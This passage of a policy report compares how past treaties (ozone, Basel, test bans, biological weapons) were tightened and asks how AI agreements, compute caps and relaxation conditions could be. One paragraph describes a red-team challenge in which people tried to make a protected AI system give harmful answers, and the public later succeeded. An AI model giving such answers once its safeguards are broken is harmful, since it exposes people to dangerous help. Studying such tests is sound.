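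- In 1999 they set limits on four pollutants at once, and in 2012 they tightened these and added fine particles.

West Germany's change of position was decisive. It had opposed strict controls until the early 1980s, when reports that its forests were dying made air pollution a major political issue. It then required its power stations to install equipment that removes sulphur from smoke, which gave it good reason to want its neighbours to do the same. Britain came to support strict controls later, as its power companies replaced coal with gas, which contains very little sulphur. In Eastern Europe, the collapse of heavy industry after 1989 cut emissions independently of diplomacy.

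Every protocol needed ratification. The 1994 sulphur protocol took four years to enter into force, and the 2012 changes took seven. Governments can evidently keep tightening a treaty without an adjustment procedure like the ozone treaty's, but it takes longer.

It is harder to say how much the protocols themselves achieved. Byrne (2015), who assessed the convention, writes that there is no definitive way to judge the effectiveness of environmental treaties, although one can assess compliance, institutions and norms fairly confidently. Good compliance with the 1985 protocol is weak evidence of its effect, because the countries that would have found a 30% cut hardest could stay out.

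### Nuclear safeguards after Iraq

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the agency's standard agreement from the early 1970s, inspectors mainly checked that a state had not diverted the nuclear material it had declared. They had little chance of finding a separate, secret programme.

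Iraq exploited this weakness. It was a member of the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors working under a UN Security Council resolution discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at a site the IAEA already knew well.

Members of the treaty review it every five years, but the reform came through the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors. In 1992 the board confirmed that the agency could ask to inspect undeclared sites, a legal power the agency already had but had hardly used. Wider access needed each state's consent, so in 1997 the board approved a model text called the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must report on many more nuclear activities, from uranium mining onward. Inspectors can visit at short notice and sample surfaces, soil or water for traces of secret work.

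More than 140 states have since brought an Additional Protocol into force. The Iraqi programme had exposed a specific fault in the rules, and fixing it placed little burden on most members because they have few nuclear facilities. But the protocol is voluntary, and Brazil and Egypt have long refused it, so the new rules are weakest where governments are unwilling to be inspected.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how an Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002. Iran had not accepted the Additional Protocol at the time. The IAEA then inspected the sites and found that Iran had violated its duties, but it could only report this to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

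### The ban on exporting hazardous waste

In 1988 villagers in Koko, Nigeria, discovered that an Italian businessman had been storing thousands of drums of toxic waste there. This and similar scandals helped produce the Basel Convention the following year. The convention allowed exports of hazardous waste to continue, but the exporting country had to notify the importing country and obtain its written consent. It also banned trade in such waste with countries outside the convention, unless a separate agreement set equivalent standards.

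Many developing countries wanted a complete ban. In 1991 African governments concluded the Bamako Convention, which prohibits imports of hazardous waste into member countries. In 1995 the Basel parties adopted an amendment banning exports from richer countries, mainly members of the OECD, to all others. The amendment did not take effect until December 2019.

Exporters and recycling companies caused some of the delay by opposing the amendment, because hazardous waste can contain valuable metals. The rest came from the amendment's wording, which required ratification by three-quarters of the parties but left unclear whether this meant the parties in 1995 or the growing number of current ones. The parties did not settle the question until 2011, when they chose the 1995 number. The European Union had put the ban into its own law in the 1990s, so the amendment had some practical effect long before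 it entered into force. Canada and Japan had still not ratified it in 2019.

A second scandal did little to speed up the ban. In 2006, contractors dumped toxic waste from a ship, the *Probo Koala*, around Abidjan in Côte d'Ivoire, and tens of thousands of people sought medical help. The ban took another 13 years to enter into force.

The same treaty can change much faster through its annexes, which list the controlled wastes. A change to an annex binds every party that does not object within six months. In May 2019 the parties used this procedure to bring most mixed and contaminated plastic waste under the consent rules, and the new controls applied from January 2021. Requiring consent is milder than prohibiting exports, so procedure is not the only difference between the plastics rules and the ban. But largely the same governments were involved in both, and the ban took 24 years while the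 plastics rules took less than two.

### Nuclear test bans

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom had first tried to ban underground tests too. They failed because the Americans wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check suspicious tremors, and the Soviets would allow no more than three.

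The preamble to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty stated that the parties wanted to end all nuclear tests, but the treaty contained no schedule for doing so and no regular review. Amendments needed the consent of all three founders, so each had a veto. When other members called a conference in 1991 to turn the treaty into a complete ban, American opposition was enough to stop them.

In the meantime, the superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more of them than before. The treaty largely ended radioactive fallout from their tests, which had been the public's main worry. It may be the clearest example of a weak agreement reducing the pressure for a strong one. But the negotiators had first tried for a ban on all tests, so without the weaker treaty in 1963, the superpowers would probably have kept testing in the atmosphere.

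Conditions for a full test ban improved after the Cold War. Countries with large arsenals had less need to test new designs, they could do some of the work on computers, and better seismology made cheating harder. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, but it is still not in force because several states whose ratification is required have not ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed.

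The treaty has still had some effect. Its monitoring network already operates around the world, and North Korea was the only state to announce a nuclear test between 1999 and 2017. Governments got much of the restraint they wanted without being legally bound, so a government could resume testing without breaking the treaty.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons. The ban is very strict, but monitoring is weak because the convention provides for no inspections. A state that suspects another of a violation can consult it or complain to the Security Council, where the accused or its allies may have a veto.

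The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Wasil and colleagues note that the convention's procedures failed to detect the programme, and that the world learned of it from defectors.

The members hold a review conference about every five years. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information about laboratories and disease outbreaks, but many states never sent the reports. In 1995 they began negotiating a protocol with declarations and visits to relevant sites. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger military and commercial secrets. That autumn someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The review conference in December still ended without agreement on a protocol.

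Biological weapons are harder to inspect for than nuclear weapons. A state can't make a nuclear bomb without uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can measure. But the equipment for growing a dangerous bacterium also makes vaccines, and a laboratory can destroy the evidence quickly. Drug companies have valuable secrets in such laboratories, so inspections may do them considerable harm while giving other states limited reassurance.

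In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen it, including on compliance and verification. They asked the group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, and in any case before the next review conference, due by 2027. The group works by consensus, and in December 2024 it failed to agree even on a package built around two modest bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to promote cooperation and assistance. The convention still has no binding system of verification, more than 50 years after it opened for signature.

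### Four features compared

The table compares these treaties on four features that could plausibly make tightening easier.

| Treaty | Did the duties get stricter? | Can members tighten them without new ratification? | Did compliance get cheaper? | Penalty for outsiders? | Visible shock? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes, to near-complete phase-out | Yes, for listed chemicals | Yes | Yes | Ozone hole |
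| European air pollution | Yes | No | Yes | No | Dying forests |
| Nuclear safeguards | Yes, for states that accept | Only in part | Not clearly, but cheap for most | Partial, through limits on nuclear exports | Iraq, 1991 |
| Basel | Slowly | Not for the export ban; yes for waste lists | Not clearly | Yes | Koko, 1988; Abidjan, 2006 |
| Test bans | Partly | No | Yes, by the 1990s | No | Fallout in the 1950s |
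| Biological weapons | No | No | No | No | Soviet programme; anthrax letters |
| Paris | Very little since 2021 | Yes, but each country only for its own pledge | Yes, for electricity and road transport | No | Many disasters, no single turning point |

No column in the table separates the three treaties that clearly became stricter from the other four. Shocks occurred in nearly every case, including biological weapons, where no strengthening followed. Compliance became cheaper under Paris and the test bans as well as under the ozone treaty. Being able to tighten duties without ratification isn't enough, since any government can raise its Paris pledge without ratification and the pledges have barely improved. It isn't essential either, since only one of the three stricter treaties, the ozone treaty, allows it for the main duties. But the Basel plastics rules suggest that it saves a lot of time.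 The Wasil review of security agreements mentions that updates can be hard to make in the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate export controls by consensus. Other states have accused Russia of single-handedly blocking updates to the arrangement's control lists.

A combination of features fits better: in all three successful cases, a shock showed members that the existing rule was failing, and most of them could afford a remedy. For biological weapons, there was a shock but no affordable remedy. Under Paris, equipment became cheaper, but no event changed governments' minds all at once. Downs would expect affordability to matter most. In his example, the countries that jointly regulated pollution of the north-east Atlantic banned oil-based fluids in drilling new wells after companies developed water-based ones.

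But nuclear safeguards fit this pattern only if "cheaper" is changed to "cheap enough", and such changes are easy to make once you know how each case turned out. The table also has only seven treaties, while four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways. A feature that has nothing to do with success and is present in exactly three of the seven treaties would match the three successes by luck once in 35 times. But a reader can try four single features and six pairs, and with ten independent tries, the chance of at least one lucky match is about one in four.

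### Which treaties start weak

The choice of cases can also mislead, since a single example doesn't show how often weak starts succeed. Advocates usually cite the ozone treaty because it worked, but critics can just as easily cite the Biological Weapons Convention.

Larger samples remove that problem, but governments may still start weak mainly where a strong agreement is impossible, so weak treaties would have a poor record even if starting weak did no harm. In a hypothetical set of 100 problems, half are easy and half are hard. Governments eventually get strong controls on 80% of the easy problems and 20% of the hard ones, whether they start weak or strong.

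| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Strong controls in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak start | 10 | 40 | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| Strict start | 40 | 10 | 34 of 50 (68%) |

Strict starts appear to work more than twice as well, even though the starting point made no difference. Something other than the starting point could likewise explain part of the gap Downs found between soft and strict agreements. He controlled for the size of each agreement, but not for how costly the problem was to solve or how easily members could check on one another.

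A fairer study would start with problems instead of treaties, and would include negotiations that produced no treaty. Researchers would rate each problem's difficulty using only what governments knew at the time, such as the expected cost of compliance and the ease of monitoring. They would then compare treaties that started weak with treaties that started strict on equally difficult problems, and judge each by how its members' behavior differed from that of similar states that didn't join. Even this would miss some differences between cases, because negotiators often know more about one another's intentions than the record shows.

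Chemical and biological weapons are about the closest historical case to such a comparison. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of both in war. Around 1970 governments decided to deal with them separately. They quickly agreed on a biological treaty without inspections and kept negotiating on chemical weapons for two more decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which they opened for signature in 1993, has routine inspections and inspections on request, and restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members. Its members finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023.

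On this evidence, waiting for a strong treaty worked better than starting with a weak one. But while governments waited, Iraq used chemical weapons extensively against Iran in the 1980s, in violation of the 1925 ban. Chemical weapons are also easier to inspect for than biological ones, because an army needs tonnes of them and large plants to make them, and the chemical industry helped design the inspections. These differences may explain both why governments settled for a weak biological treaty and why they have been unable to strengthen it.

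## What the first AI agreements provide for tightening

Governments have so far started weak on artificial intelligence. By December 2026 they had one binding treaty, not yet in force, along with several declarations, regular talks and a set of voluntary promises by companies. Almost none of these have a workable procedure for making their duties stricter. Proposals for future agreements cover this in much more detail, but they differ on whether to begin with mild or strict duties.

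### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention requires parties to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). Most of the duties are general. For example, each party must take measures to ensure transparency and oversight, and must consider whether to ban uses that it finds incompatible with human rights.

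The convention's full duties apply only to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each party must also address risks from other companies, either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it can change its choice at any time. Norway and the EU have promised to apply the principles, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The convention doesn't cover national defence, and parties don't have to apply it to national security. It also leaves out most research on systems not yet available for use, so it barely covers how companies train new models.

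Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects these exemptions, including one for most private-sector activity, to limit the convention's effect. Parties must still address private-sector activity, so "exemption" is slightly too strong, but a government could meet that duty by doing very little.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, but only the EU had ratified, on 15 May. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. The convention enters into force at least three months after the last required ratification. If that ratification arrived in mid-December 2026, the convention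 would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) discusses why governments have been slow to ratify the convention. Some of the reasons are routine, such as the need for parliamentary approval. But ratification would also start the work of the Conference of the Parties, which could gradually develop shared expectations about how governments should regulate AI. Some governments may not want that, especially if their competitors stay out. It is plausible, then, that expected tightening discourages states from joining, although this is an inference and not something governments have said. Mujib Jimoh, the lawyer whose analysis Portfolio reports, calls the convention "expressive hard law" because signing it already improves a government's reputation, while the convention's institutions have yet to start work.

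#### Review and amendment

Once the convention is in force, each party must report on its measures within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference of the Parties will meet whenever necessary, or when a majority of the parties asks. It can consider changes to the convention and recommend how to interpret it. Each party sets up its own body to oversee compliance, and the convention has no standing panel of experts.

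Amendments to the convention are very hard to adopt. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council's member governments, must approve the text, and then every party must accept it. If each party independently has a 95% chance of accepting an amendment within five years, the chance that all accept is 77% with five parties and 34% with 21. The convention will therefore become harder to amend as more parties join. The ozone treaty's adjustments avoid this problem because they bind even parties that vote against them.

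Protocols are a more likely route. The preamble recognises that further instruments may supplement the convention, and in 2003 and 2022 the Council added protocols to its 2001 convention on cybercrime. Reluctant governments couldn't block a protocol but could decline to join it.

### Talks and declarations open to most countries

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. UN members had promised the panel a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact, as Scholefield and colleagues note. The panel's 40 experts write a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI and present it at the Dialogue, where governments and others discuss AI policy. The General Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

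The panel's report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts can describe a danger but can't tell governments to adopt a particular rule. The Dialogue can't bind anyone. Under the ozone treaty, expert reports went to a meeting that could change limits. Here there are no limits to change, so governments would need to negotiate a separate agreement to create them.

A series of AI summits has produced a similar mixture of evidence and voluntary statements. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm from advanced AI but set no limits. The British government also commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Experts from 33 countries contributed to the January 2025 edition.

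The first summit, called the AI Safety Summit, was followed by summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The Paris meeting was called the AI Action Summit and the New Delhi meeting the AI Impact Summit. The names alone are weak evidence, but the agenda did widen, and the names reflect that. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement. Each host largely chooses its summit's agenda, and no rule requires a new declaration to go further than the last.

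### The United States and China

On 25 September 2026, after a two-day summit in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's name for AI. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel to communicate about incidents. China's State Council confirmed both arrangements the next day, but called the technology AI. Neither statement, as quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one.

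These arrangements fall well short of a treaty. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The governments did set a time for their next exchange, which the White House promised by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

In November, before travelling to China, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US-China AI dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes his speech in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* describes the same aims and adds that Bessent warned against illusions about the two countries' differences on AI.

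Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, then met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that in its summary of the meeting. The new understanding is broader, but it is hard to call it a tightening, because neither government has published its wording and it would be difficult to hold either leader to it.

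Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The dialogue is compatible with that position because it doesn't limit what either country can build.

The incident channel could still become stricter. The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 only gave them a way to talk. In 1971 they signed an agreement that required each to notify the other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Washington and Beijing could similarly agree on a list of AI incidents they must report, and later agree on what each must do after receiving a report. They would have to negotiate each step, since the announcements contain no procedure for adding duties.

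### Promises by companies

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety policies. Each company would set thresholds for severe risks and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. Each company writes its own commitment, as governments do under the Paris Agreement, but nothing obliges the company to promise more later.

One of the 16 companies, Anthropic, has since loosened its policy. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the version that took effect in February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The reasoning resembles the free-riding problem between countries. Anthropic could make the change without anyone else's consent, whereas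 a treaty party would have to persuade the others or formally withdraw to escape a similar duty.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary agreement between the US government and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. He said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

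External auditors could produce evidence that companies would not publish themselves. But the accord is voluntary, so any stricter terms need the companies' consent, and a company that dislikes them can leave without breaking the law. The accord also applies only to American companies, so tightening it would not restrain their foreign competitors. Congress could turn its terms into law, which would bind the American companies but still not their foreign competitors.

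### Framework conventions with protocols planned in advance

Scholefield and colleagues review proposals for stronger international agreements. Two of the proposals would start weak but set out the later steps in more detail than the Council of Europe did.

Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos recommend a framework convention on AI. Separate treaties on safety, research and benefit-sharing could leave governments with a patchwork of rules, whereas a single convention could cover all three subjects. It could set precise duties where governments already agree and vaguer ones where they don't. To prevent it from staying vague, Maas and Villalobos would list the possible protocols at the start, with timetables for negotiating them. They would also create a verification institution immediately and offer members market access and a share of AI's benefits.

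A timetable makes it harder for governments to forget about a protocol, but it doesn't guarantee that they will agree on one. The European protocol on nitrogen oxides had such a timetable, and its members still took 11 years to adopt new limits. Setting up verification early is probably the more valuable part of the plan, because a later protocol could use the existing inspectors and data.

Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose beginning with a framework convention but aim for strict rules, and they list nine possible protocols. Under their plan, only an international laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk. Nobody could develop models above a second, "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control methods became available.

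Some researchers doubt that governments can ratify even a framework soon. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick expect short-term progress to come from declarations and non-binding agreements, which could make treaties easier to reach later. Robert Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify whether countries meet its standards, possibly without a treaty. To keep its certificate, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. The ozone treaty has similar trade measures, which most existing AI instruments lack.

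### A limit that depends on test results

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty. Any model trained with computation above a set threshold would need rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and risk management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

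Under this design, the treaty can become stricter in practice without a change to its text. If models become more dangerous, more of them fail their audits and the institutes order more pauses. Governments negotiate the threshold and the test once, instead of negotiating each new restriction.

However, the tests are immature. Britain's own institute has said that evaluations can't certify that a system is safe. Small changes in a question's wording can alter the results considerably. The analyst Luca Righetti points out that although a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, passing doesn't necessarily mean it is dangerous. For instance, a model may answer hard questions about biology without being able to help a beginner make a weapon.

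The strictness of the treaty will therefore depend largely on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose auditors examine 100 models, find 30 clearly safe and 10 clearly dangerous, and can't decide about the other 60. If the institutes have to prove danger, 90 models go ahead, compared with only 30 if developers have to prove safety, as Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil recommend. Governments that agreed on the threshold and the tests could still disagree about what the treaty required.

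The threshold itself also needs updating. Researchers measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set their lowest thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. As methods improve, developers need less computation to reach the same ability. If the amount needed halves every year, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in five years will be as capable as one trained with 3.2 × 10²⁵ today, which is more than three times the level at which the EU's AI Act treats a model as a systemic risk.

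A fixed limit on computation thus becomes weaker each year, and governments have to keep lowering it to maintain the original level of control. Even the ozone treaty's adjustment procedure takes more than a year, and at the rate in this example, the ability that the limit permits would more than double in that time. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months, which would require governments to delegate the decision to a much smaller body.

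### Strict limits from the beginning

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a full draft of a strict agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that using current methods to build AI far more capable than humans would probably lead to human extinction. The agreement would last until developers could build such AI safely, which could take decades.

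The proposed agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. According to the proposal's estimates, two existing models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, used four and five times as much computation as the higher limit allows. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones on that scale. Anyone with more than 16 advanced AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Because better methods would gradually weaken the limit, the agreement would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence.

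The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit others. Members could change the thresholds after the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues keep the number of decision-makers small so that members can make these changes quickly. If both countries must approve a change and each has a 95% chance of doing so, it passes 90% of the time. But with so few members, a quarrel between the two governments could stop every revision. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and could face sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt their development of superintelligence.

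Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist yet. They too would begin with smaller steps, following a staged plan that builds from current conditions to the final agreement. Unlike with a framework convention, governments would know from the start which limits they were working towards.

### When to relax a strict limit

A strict agreement needs a way to loosen its limits if AI becomes safer, since otherwise countries would give up the benefits of AI for no reason. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, calls a stated test for loosening the limits a "relaxation condition". He assumes that the NATO countries and China agree to cap the computation used for training, and that they raise the cap each time they meet a condition.

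Past treaties offer little guidance on when an agreement should end. Finke examined the ozone, climate, biological weapons and several nuclear and naval treaties, and found none that specified criteria for voiding the whole treaty, such as a test of whether the danger had passed. Most instead describe how a single state can leave. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, for example, let either side withdraw if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, and the United States did so in 2002. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one country's notice could end the treaty for everyone after a minimum term. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty expired two years later.

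Finke rates possible conditions by how well they track the real risk, how easily states can verify them, how much freedom they leave states, and whether similar conditions have worked before.

| Condition for relaxing or ending the limit | Tracks the risk | Can be verified | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
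| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

None of these conditions rates high on both of the first two measures. A date is easy to check but provides no evidence of safety. A lack of incidents is slightly better evidence, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents deliberately, and models that are harmless under the limit might be dangerous without it.

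Progress in safety research tracks the risk best, but results can be hard to interpret. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers. Nobody succeeded on all ten test questions, but several people did so within five days when the developers opened a similar challenge to the public. If governments had relaxed a limit after the first test, they would have relied on a result that didn't hold up in wider use.

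Finke therefore recommends that the limit apply at once, for five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. He compares this with the Vienna Convention on ozone, but the parties to that convention postponed the limits themselves.

The arrangement is weakest when talks fail, because a government that wanted the limit to end could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Finke warns that if developers expect a time limit not to be renewed, they can use the last years to prepare for rapid expansion. Keeping the limit in force until the parties agreed on a condition would stop a government from ending it this way, but it would also let governments that oppose AI veto any relaxation, and others might refuse to join for that reason. Finke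 suggests that a chosen subset of the parties could decide instead, which would reduce both problems.

His agreement would also let a state withdraw on four months' notice after an extraordinary event, such as a rival outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to catch up. He chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long. That is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in the study he cites. He would leave the withdrawal clause out if governments could reliably stop outsiders from building such centres.

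### Tightening provisions compared

The 1987 ozone treaty is included below for comparison, and the last row is a draft that no government has adopted.

| Instrument | Expert review | Stricter rules that bind without new ratification | Penalty for staying outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty, 1987 | Yes, at least every four years | Yes, for listed chemicals | Yes, trade bans |
| Council of Europe convention (not in force) | No standing panel | No, every party must accept an amendment | No |
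| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Yes, every year | No binding rules | No |
| AI summits | Yes, through the *International AI Safety Report* | No binding rules | No |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | None announced | No binding rules | No |
| White House Accord | External auditors for companies | No binding rules | None in law |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Yes, by a technical body | Yes, members can change the thresholds | Yes, export controls and possible sanctions |

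## Whether the conditions for tightening hold for AI

A well-drafted AI treaty could include a better tightening procedure than any existing AI instrument has. But the ozone parties also had favorable conditions, several of which look weaker for AI. Their problem developed slowly enough for them to react, compliance got cheaper, trade measures discouraged countries from staying out, and a visible shock convinced governments that the first limits were too loose.

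### Time between reviews

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates that this length doubles every 4.2 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) also puts the doubling time at about four months.

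The London ozone adjustments became binding about eight months after governments adopted them in 1990. If the length of tasks that AI systems can handle doubled every four months, it would quadruple during such a wait. Over a four-year review cycle, it would double 12 times, reaching 4,096 times its starting value.

The second figure is only an illustration. It implies that if AI systems can do 16-hour tasks today, systems in four years could do 65,536-hour tasks, or about 33 years of full-time work, and nobody has tested anything like that. METR says that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. The figure also depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, which would mean a factor of about 116 over four years. Longer tasks also don't translate directly into greater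 danger. But even at the slower rate, experts who reported every four years would mostly be assessing systems that developers had already replaced.

Finke argues that ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, while AI development is fast and exponential. He considers this difference crucial, so he would apply limits to AI from the start.

But speed also brings evidence sooner. Scientists published the theory of ozone depletion in 1974 and didn't report the Antarctic hole until 1985, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. Governments could also let officials act between meetings. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both accept it. At a four-month doubling time, task length grows by about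 19% in 30 days. The draft schedules full reviews every three years, enough time for nine doublings, and its commentary accepts that this may be too long. An AI treaty could therefore keep up with the technology only if governments delegated far more authority than the ozone parties did.

### How a fixed limit loosens

A fixed limit on training computation weakens as methods improve, whereas a tonne of CFCs does the same damage whichever year a factory makes it. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, after four years an unchanged cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would permit models as capable as those that once required 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 81 times as much (3 × 3 × 3 × 3).

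Estimates of the rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the computation needed halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds gains of four to eight times a year for two families of Meta's LLaMA models, depending on the family and the method. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates from three to 60 times a year.

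| Source | Efficiency gain per year | After four years, a fixed cap permits what once took |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 3 times | 81 times as much |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 16 to 1,296 times |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) | 53 times (10 to about 1,600) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4 to 8 times | 256 to 4,096 times |
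| Barnett | 3 to 60 times | 81 to 13 million times |

These estimates aren't independent. Several draw on the same 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and concluded that efficiency had improved about 22,000-fold.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, challenge how widely that figure applies. They retrained small models without particular innovations and measured how much more computation the models needed. For small models, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain over the whole period, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. Much of the remaining gain came from the switch to the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. Its advantage over the older design was 7.9-fold at an easy performance target and 29-fold at a harder one, so it helps more as models get larger.

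If gains are smaller at small scale, a low cap loosens more slowly than in the table. With gains of 1.5 times a year, the cap would permit only about five times as much after four years. But the models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP allows far larger models, so the slow rate probably doesn't apply to them.

A cap might also slow the discovery of better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which new algorithms help only those with more computation to use them, so abilities eventually stop improving once computation stops growing. It also offers another explanation for Gundlach's results: researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. A cap would give them good reason to look for methods that work within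 it. Nobody has yet developed frontier AI under a binding cap, so we don't know which effect would be stronger.

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, governments would have to halve the cap about every seven and a half months to keep it equally strict, which they can't do forever. Scher and colleagues propose leaving clusters of up to 16 advanced chips unmonitored. If that limit also fell to a third each year, it would reach a single chip after about two and a half years. Governments would then have to monitor individual chips or, as Scher and colleagues also propose, restrict research into better algorithms, which is much harder to define and police than a number of operations.

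### What could play the part of substitutes

People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and didn't care whether CFCs produced it, so a substitute could satisfy them and chemical companies could profit from selling it. But someone who wants the most capable AI system wants what a cap restricts. As systems become more capable, they become more valuable to companies and armies, so obeying the same cap may mean giving up more each year.

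For many practical uses, there are substitutes for larger general models. A hospital may need a system that reads scans, and a carmaker may need one that drives. Scher and colleagues would exempt such specialised systems and let people keep using existing general models. If companies can earn most of their money from these, a cap on larger models costs them less. The substitutes work badly for a government that wants a military lead, or for a developer that has promised investors a machine able to do any job.

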